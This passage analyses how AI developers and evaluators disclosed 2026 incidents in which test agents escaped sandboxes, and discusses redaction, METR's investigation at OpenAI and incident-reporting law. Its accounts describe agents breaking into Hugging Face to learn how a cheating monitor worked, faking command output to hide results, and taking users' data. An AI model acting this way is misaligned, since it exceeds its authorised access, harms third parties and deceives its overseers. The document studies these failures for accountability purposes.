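On 30 July, Anthropic promised to release a "lightly redacted" transcript of the PyPI run within a week. It announced the release on 9 September, nearly five weeks late, together with its alignment assessment.

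If Anthropic had published the transcript on time, outsiders could have checked its July explanation, that the model believed it was in a simulation, against the model's own words a month before Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Early in the transcript, the model wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page seemed like "the REAL internet", but it rejected that idea one step later.

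Anthropic may have needed the time to protect people. The run lasted 1,881 actions, and someone had to find everything in the transcript that could identify the security company the model had broken into or give a reader access to the company's systems.

"Lightly redacted" describes how much material an evaluator has removed, but readers also need to know what kind. While a missing company name hardly affects an analysis of the model's behaviour, leaving out the results the model saw just before a harmful action could change the conclusion, since the dispute is about whether those results looked real. Evaluators should therefore mark each redaction and explain why they made it.

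Outsiders can read the run in the transcript and count how often the model acknowledged signs of the real internet. But without access to the model, they can't repeat Anthropic's measurements of its internal activity, which Anthropic called weak evidence.

Anthropic deserves some credit for releasing the transcript of the run that worried it most, when the research model's run, which ended with the model stopping, would have been better publicity. It said in July that it could not release the others yet because it had to protect the affected organisations. That is a good reason, particularly for the company whose users' chat histories Opus 4.7 had downloaded. But it means the public has to rely on Anthropic's summary for three of the four incidents.

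### Six days inside OpenAI

One way around this is to let a few outsiders read what the public can't. METR proposed on 28 July that AI companies keep systematic records of misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the worst cases in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted independent researchers to do these investigations, or at least to review the company's own. METR does this kind of work, so it stood to benefit from the proposal, but few other organisations could have done it at short notice.

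The next day METR reached an agreement with OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, working under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The question was fair, though the likely answer would move some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

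The agreement left out several questions METR thinks such an investigation should cover, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI discussed the training in its own report, but no outsider checked what it wrote. The agreement also excluded the extent of the damage, which probably mattered more to Hugging Face's customers than the agents' reasoning did.

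Accounts differ slightly on the period the investigation covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 7 to 13 July. The investigators say that the period began on 26 June, but they saw only one transcript from before 6 July. In practice, they could not examine the days around 27 June, when OpenAI's staff saw the message board and let the test continue.

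### What the investigators could check

At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited them back and expanded their access to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

They also tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. This simple check would be worth repeating whenever a company chooses the evidence that an outside investigator sees.

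About 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators' account differs on two points from OpenAI's report, which came out the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand.

The accounts differ first on motive. OpenAI wrote that its models had been trying to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. The agents wrongly believed that a program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. An evaluator who accepted OpenAI's explanation would lock away the answers, but that would not have removed this motive.

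OpenAI and the investigators also differ about the records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate records had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, the investigators found false output that an agent had used to disguise the result of a command. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from those the investigators examined. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones. Anyone who relies on a transcript to tell a victim what an agent took should compare it with other logs.

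The investigators disclosed a weakness in their methods. They could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis, with mistakes that they did not notice for some time. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive when it submitted a change to Hugging Face's private code. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

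CrowdStrike did another outside check for OpenAI, which says the firm was hired to help its lawyers. Companies often hire investigators this way, partly because it can help keep the findings confidential in a lawsuit. The public therefore learns only what OpenAI chooses to say about CrowdStrike's work.

### Who decides what an investigator may print

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of its scope and terms. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

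A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", and thought that OpenAI could punish unwelcome findings by refusing future access. The investigators partly concede this. They wrote that they had been conscious of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

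The objection is overstated, because the report contradicts OpenAI on the motive and describes false records that OpenAI might have preferred not to discuss. But the commenter is right that readers can't see what the investigators decided not to insist on.

One good safeguard against this is the statement at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. If OpenAI had insisted on an important cut and refused to let the investigators describe it, the investigators could have changed the statement. Every outside investigation should include such a statement, and the investigator should control its wording.

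The cuts the investigators noted were mostly commercial. OpenAI removed figures on transcript lengths and its agents' budgets, and some information about how it had trained and used the research model. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report to OpenAI, so they had to paraphrase others.

A company is entitled to protect its trade secrets, but these cuts did little to prevent an attack. They may even have made defence harder, because knowing the agents' budgets would help other companies estimate what a similar attack would cost and how soon criminals could afford one.

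Anthropic has also withheld evidence. In METR's assessment of 5 November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could see METR's conclusion but had little with which to test it. An earlier review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, lists some of the non-public evidence METR used, including an internal review, some results of Anthropic's monitoring and five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report. The list at least shows readers what kind of evidence they have to take on trust.

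Companies should label each redaction as commercial, private or dangerous, because some reasons for withholding last longer than others. A dangerous detail may become safe to publish once everyone has installed a fix, but a person's name may never be without consent. A commercial secret about a model usually loses its value once better models are on sale, so a company could promise to restore passages redacted for commercial reasons after a year or two. Companies should never use a commercial reason to withhold something that an affected party needs.

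### Longer access and two levels of secrecy

Anthropic gave METR broader terms for its investigation of the four Claude incidents. In September, Anthropic said METR could see transcripts from outside the incident period and that employees could share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. These terms would let METR examine whether the incidents were part of a wider pattern, which was not possible in the OpenAI investigation. The value of this access to the public also depends on what METR may publish.

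AISI and Anthropic made a different arrangement for Järviniemi and colleagues' investigation of the GitHub incident. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read versions without the sensitive information. Anthropic published its own analysis, and AISI was giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

Two levels of access suit an incident that involved private individuals. Most of the people checking the analysis needed to see what information the model had about the maintainer and what it did next, but they didn't need to know who the maintainer was.

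AISI followed the same approach in the published report. It replaced the details it removed from quotations with labels such as "other user" or "issue number", so readers can follow the model's reasoning without learning whom it was about. It also said that it had picked some quotations for clarity, and gave separate figures for how often each kind of reasoning occurred. Reuters had already identified the project by then, so the labels could not restore anyone's privacy, but they avoided giving more people a reason to look for the people involved.

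None of these arrangements gave the affected parties a say in what the investigators asked. An evaluator could let each affected party add one question to the investigators' list and read the parts of the transcript that concern its own systems. Hugging Face, for example, might have asked whether the agents had kept copies of anything they took.

### A weakness in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods.

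The companies found this risk through testing and did not report that anyone had been harmed. There was no victim to notify, but anyone who relies on the affected algorithms could be harmed. Coordinated disclosure is also harder than usual because no single company can write a patch. Everyone who uses a weak algorithm has to replace it, which can take years.

The companies said that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. This was the one part of the statement that the public could use, because it gave organisations that had been putting off the switch to those standards a reason to hurry. Both companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

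But organisations could not tell from the statement which of their systems were at risk, so they did not know what to replace first. The uncertainty also did financial harm, with Bitcoin's price falling sharply. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, 2026) covered the fall and the Financial Times's report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The companies could have reassured many people by saying this themselves, but each algorithm they ruled out would have narrowed the search for attackers.

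Independent cryptographers could not check the claim without the methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency's confirmation is better than relying on two companies that benefit when people think their models are powerful, but a foreign bank or a small software company still had to trust a government's statement.

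Withholding the methods was right while so many systems still depended on the algorithms. Whether to withhold the algorithms' names is harder to decide, because attackers could use them to direct their own models at finding the weaknesses, but defenders need them to plan. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may soon do the same, and secrecy would then protect fewer people. The companies and the government could set a date for naming the algorithms, even if they keep the methods secret for longer.

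## Legal duties and regular incident reports, to December 2026

Publishing an account of a test accident was voluntary in 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July that no law in force required developers to tell the public about such events. Some laws require a private report to an authority, but none of those described here clearly requires an evaluator to warn a company whose systems its agent has broken into.

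### Who must report, and when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes a reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. European and British data-protection laws cover breaches of personal data in nearly the same way.

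| Law | Who must report | To whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations | California's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The same | 72 hours after the company concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
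| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Providers that have signed it | The same | The same, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU and UK data-protection law | The organisation responsible for the data | The data-protection regulator, and the people concerned if the risk to them is high | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible, for the regulator; without undue delay for the people |

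Both American laws also set a 24-hour deadline for telling a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### California's threshold

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
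- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the law, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight can create a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in was this type of event, but it was far too small to qualify. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The law didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

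KQED gave another reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of event, and only to deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A hacking test measures whether a model can break into computers, not whether it will deceive its developer, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply if an agent in such a test faked its records to fool the developer's monitors.

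OpenAI's agents came close to this when they faked the results of some commands, but it would be hard to argue that those small experiments materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Deleting the exclusion would therefore have made little difference in 2026.

A report that met the threshold still wouldn't warn the victim. The law says the state may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but doesn't mention affected parties. Reports are also exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary with anonymised totals. Until then, outsiders can't easily know whether anyone has reported anything. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

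California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report, but this law doesn't fine them if they fail to.

New York's version, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, requires faster reporting and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The deadline runs from when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the developer can't delay its report by refusing to reach a conclusion. But the law copies California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. Illinois has passed a similar law, and Lehane welcomes the convergence on behalf of OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. If more states copy the definition, a developer could comply with all their laws without reporting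 a break-in like those of 2026.

Some people want California to go further. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has proposed an amendment that would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That closely matches the harm that occurred in 2026, and monitoring would help developers notice such harm sooner. But Engadget does not quote OpenAI asking that developers be required to tell the third party.

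### Europe's lower bar

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of European rules that protect fundamental rights, and protection of personal data is one of those rights. An evaluation that exposed Europeans' data might therefore count as one even if nobody was hurt.

The code of practice allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the Act still applies to Meta.

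The Act may still not cover the next incident, as Herbosch has warned. One possible gap is its exemption for research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, which a developer could claim for an accident that involved only an unreleased model. The Hugging Face incident involved one released model and one unreleased model.

### Contractors and public institutes

The American laws apply to whoever trained the model, so contractors such as Irregular and public institutes such as AISI have no duty to report under them. New York's law also excludes government bodies and academic research at the state's universities. The EU AI Act puts the duty to report on the model's provider.

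For example, AISI held the evidence of its July incident, but under these laws only Anthropic and OpenAI could have had anything to report. They would have depended on AISI to tell them about the incident.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to both states, which gives a contractor a way to volunteer information. The states must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

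Data-protection law applies to contractors and public bodies as well as developers, but its duty to report breaches falls on the organisation responsible for the data, which is usually the victim.

### A few hundred rows of data

In April 2026 a Claude model in one of Irregular's tests took several hundred rows of data from a real company. Anthropic had identified the incident by 24 July and contacted the company on 27 July. Nobody has said publicly where the company is based, but suppose the rows contained personal data covered by European or British law.

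Anthropic, as the developer, had nothing to report under SB 53. The RAISE Act wouldn't have required a report either, even if it had been in force. The EU AI Act might have required one, depending on how serious the break-in was. If it was a serious cybersecurity breach, the code's five-day reporting deadline would have been 29 July. That report would have gone to the AI Office, so the company that was broken into would still have needed a separate warning.

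Irregular, the contractor, had no duty under any of the AI laws. Its duties under data-protection law are less clear. Any organization that stores a transcript containing customers' details is arguably responsible for that copy. If so, it would have to keep the copy secure. It might also have to tell the customers that it has their data, normally within a month, unless that would take disproportionate effort. It is hard to predict how a regulator would apply this rule to data that an AI agent came across in a database, because legislators did not write it for that case.

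The affected company had the clearest duty, which began only once it knew about the breach. Under European guidance, a company counts as aware once an outsider has shown it clear evidence that its data has leaked. Anthropic's message of 27 July would probably have been enough. The company would then have had until 30 July, the day Anthropic published its account, to tell the regulator.

So all three organisations could have met their reporting deadlines while the 433 users in that database heard nothing for three months. The rules depend on the organisation that holds the data discovering a breach or hearing about it from someone else, but they don't specify who should report it to that organisation.

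The company would also have needed Anthropic's help to write its report. A regulator asks roughly how many people and records a breach affected, what the consequences are likely to be, and what the company has done about it. The company can send this information in stages. But if its logs are poor, the best evidence of what the agent read is in the evaluator's transcript.

The bicycle shop would have the same problem, with fewer people to deal with it. Its six employees would have 72 hours to report a breach that someone else's test caused. The shop would probably also have to write to all 2,300 customers, because the agent read passwords that they may use elsewhere. If the contractor sent only a vague warning, the shop might have to assume that every record was compromised.

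Data-breach law would not help if the agent had taken only business secrets. At Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents took four private code repositories. Their theft was a breach of personal data only if they contained personal details.

### Liability as a reason to stay quiet

An evaluator that does warn its victim may be handing over evidence for a lawsuit.

An evaluator that thought its sandbox was closed probably faces less criminal risk than a deliberate attacker, because it did not mean to access anyone's computer without permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires them to know that they lack permission. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a similar attack by a foreign state would likely violate the US law, but he was answering a hypothetical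 question about a deliberate attack.

This defence gets weaker after the first accident. If an evaluator knows its agents have reached the internet and runs the same test again without fixing the connection, it has reason to expect that they might break into something. Its own records of the earlier accident would show what it knew. A cautious lawyer might therefore want the evaluator to write down as little as possible, even though the affected party needs a full written account.

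Civil claims are a more realistic worry. The company that lost the data could sue for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, and would probably argue that the evaluator had been negligent. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was partly to blame.

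AB 316 is fair to victims. Without it, a developer could build an agent to act on its own and then use that independence as a defense. But it also makes a claim slightly easier to win, which gives an evaluator another reason to hope the harm goes unnoticed.

A hypothetical example shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose a break-in costs the victim $40,000, and the victim has a 5 per cent chance of ever tracing it to the evaluator. The evaluator can expect to pay $40,000 if it discloses the break-in, but only $2,000 on average if it doesn't. For concealment to cost as much as disclosure, a court or regulator would have to add a $760,000 penalty each time it caught an evaluator concealing such a break-in. SB 53 allows fines that large, but not for failing to report an incident of this size.

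A company that hides an accident may lose far more reputation and future business if a journalist finds out. Small contractors have less to fear from journalists than OpenAI does, but they may have more to fear from their customers. If a contractor's engineer calls the state about a customer's model, the firm may lose its biggest contract. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law protects only developers' own employees who work on serious risks, so evaluation providers have no protection from retaliation if they make a report or help with a government investigation.

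New York's law states that it does not prevent a large developer from arguing that another person or company was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, wrote that the governor wanted to "dampen the sting of liability" in this way. A developer can then report the facts without accepting all the blame. But it also has a strong incentive to fill the report with its contractor's mistakes, as Meta did in its short public statement about Irregular.

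### Protection for prompt reporters

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine, according to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026). The panel treated the Hugging Face break-in as an early warning that people could lose control of AI systems.

American aviation encourages people to report their own mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can send a report to NASA, which removes the names and analyses it. If the pilot reports within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

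Under a similar arrangement, an evaluator that warned the affected party within a day or two, saved its records and reported to an authority would face no fine for the accident. It might also get a promise that nobody could use the warning itself as proof of negligence. Customers would have to agree not to punish a contractor for reporting.

The obvious objection is that this rewards carelessness. An evaluator could save money on its sandbox, break into someone's database and escape the consequences by sending an e-mail about it. The victim never agreed to take that risk, and it would be unfair to make them bear the losses for the sake of better safety data.

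This is a good argument against full immunity, but it doesn't rule out a narrower protection. The aviation scheme waives the regulator's penalties but leaves injured people free to claim compensation. An evaluator could likewise avoid a fine but still pay for the repairs. The protection also shouldn't cover an evaluator that ignored earlier warnings. If it depended only on how quickly the final notice was sent, OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face break-in would count as exemplary, despite the alarm of 27 June.

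A more practical difficulty is that an evaluator faces no penalty under SB 53 for a break-in of this size, so it would gain nothing from a waiver. Pilots, by contrast, report to NASA because the regulator could otherwise take away their licences. Legislators would need to create a duty to warn affected parties before they could offer leniency to evaluators that warned them promptly.

### OpenAI's regular reports

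Developers can also report incidents regularly without a legal duty to do so. In September OpenAI published misalignment reports on individual cases in which its models had acted against the company's intentions. Dramatic accidents usually get an announcement anyway, but a series of reports can also cover near misses and odd behaviour that would never make the news.

One report, dated 16 September, covers events on 8 and 15 May, early in the agents' use of OpenAI's software store as a message board. OpenAI found that models in training did this when missing files made their tasks impossible. If OpenAI had published even a paragraph about this in May, other evaluators could have checked their own software stores several weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

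Of the 22 incidents that Bouke examined, six came from training or internal tests and first became public in September. In one, agents posted users' images to public hosting sites. In another, from October 2025, an agent uploaded files to the web so that it could cite them, and the incident was made public 11 months later. A research page is useful for informing other developers, but people whose images ended up on a public site are unlikely to see it, so they need a private message as well.

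OpenAI's disclosure about an Australian government statistics portal took less time, though still more than three months. One of its agents gained access to the portal during an evaluation on 18 June. By Bouke's account, OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on 11 August, and disclosed it after another 44 days, on 24 September.

OpenAI had spoken about the Hugging Face intrusion much sooner, but that intrusion was already public, and nobody outside seems to have been asking about the portal. Part of the 44 days may have been spent checking the facts with the Australian authorities, which would be a good reason to wait before publishing. Judging the delay depends on when the portal's operator was told, and Bouke doesn't give that date. Six weeks is acceptable for a public account if the operator was told on 12 August, but much too long if the operator found out at the same time as everybody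 else.

The seriousness of the case was also disputed. The day after the disclosure, The Record ran a story headlined "Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal", which Bouke cites. Bouke attributes the access to an open internet connection, an exposed or shared credential, and permissions on a live resource. Using a password that somebody left in public is less serious than defeating a system's security, though the owner needs to know about either. An evaluator that publishes should say which happened, because most readers will assume "hacked" means the second.

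### What registries can and can't count

Several groups collect incidents so that people can learn from more than one company's account. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents, disclosed from 2022 to 2026. The researchers started with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged the duplicates. Every entry needs a link to a source and a supporting quotation. They set aside 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve any supporting source.

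Somebody suffered real harm in 184 of the 487 records, or 38 per cent. That share mostly reflects how people found out about the events, so it is a poor measure of the risk of using an agent. Harm occurred in 87 of the 92 failures that no attacker had triggered, but in only two of the 199 cases where researchers had responsibly reported a flaw. If researchers reported another 200 flaws next year, the overall share would fall even if agents were causing just as much damage.

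Kumar and colleagues say their registry can't be used to estimate failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many accidents never became public. NASA gives the same warning about its aviation reports. Registries are better for finding out what can go wrong, so that evaluators can check whether they have prepared for it in their own tests.

How a registry counts incidents also matters to affected parties. Kumar and colleagues treat one event or campaign as one record, however many victims it has. This avoids counting the same story several times, but would hide most of the people harmed by a fault like Irregular's. The registry also leaves financial losses out of its main analysis because too few sources report them. Evaluators could easily fill that gap by stating, with the victim's permission, what the victim spent on repairs.

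Bouke looked more closely at a smaller set of 22 incidents, 12 of which happened in evaluations, and checked what each account left out. Nine accounts don't say whether the agent could have completed its task without breaking the rules, and five don't say whether it stopped or carried on. Only one, Anthropic's account of the model whose command to quit didn't work, says whether the agent had any way to stop. Most accounts of the evaluation incidents don't give the date of detection.

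These omissions make it hard to learn from the incidents. Evaluators could remove an impossible task, or give the agent a way to give up, if they knew that was the problem. Bouke notes that 19 of the 22 cases involved an open internet connection from an environment meant to be isolated. But the accounts don't record how many forbidden attempts the environment blocked, so readers can't distinguish a sandbox that stopped 999 attempts and missed one from a sandbox that stopped none.

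One person did most of the coding for this audit, and some of the judgements are unreliable. A second reader of the same 22 accounts agreed with the first in only 55 per cent of cases about whether the task was possible. Most of the disagreements were about whether an account contained enough detail to tell, which tends to support Bouke's complaint.

Disclosure dates are hard to establish even in careful work. Bouke lists the break-ins by Google's Gemini as disclosed in August, although Google said nothing until 18 September. The source is Irregular's account, which Bouke dates to 14 August, noting that the page also shows a date of 22 September. Irregular may have added the details about Gemini after Google spoke, but readers can't tell because the page doesn't distinguish the August text from any September additions.

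Company filings for investors are even less useful to affected parties. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents of all kinds with the US securities filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company had not listed that type of risk before the incident and did not add it in its next filing. Companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents themselves. Securities law bases disclosure on what would matter to a reasonable investor, and an incident affecting a few hundred rows of a third party's data rarely threatens a large developer's profits.

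### A shared form

The form that Longpre and colleagues launched in July is one candidate for a shared standard. Irregular promised a white paper after its incidents, but guidance from one contractor wouldn't bind its competitors or its customers. OpenAI has asked Congress for national rules that include clear incident reporting.

Bouke proposes a short list that any incident account should contain:

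- whether the agent could have completed the task within the rules
- whether it had a way to stop or ask for help, and whether it used it
- what let it out, such as an open connection or an exposed password
- how many agents took part and how they communicated
- the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure

An evaluator could fill in this list on one page without naming a victim or explaining an attack. Using it would have revealed several of the omissions of 2026, including Google's missing dates.

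But Bouke designed it to measure how agents behave, so it omits what an affected party would want to know. It has no entry for what the agent took, changed or left behind, or for whether the evaluator has cleaned it up. It also doesn't record when the evaluator privately warned the affected party. An evaluator could complete every item and publish on time without ever telling the company whose data its agent read. Adding the date of the warning would show any delay, and an evaluator that had to write "not yet notified" might notify the company before publishing.
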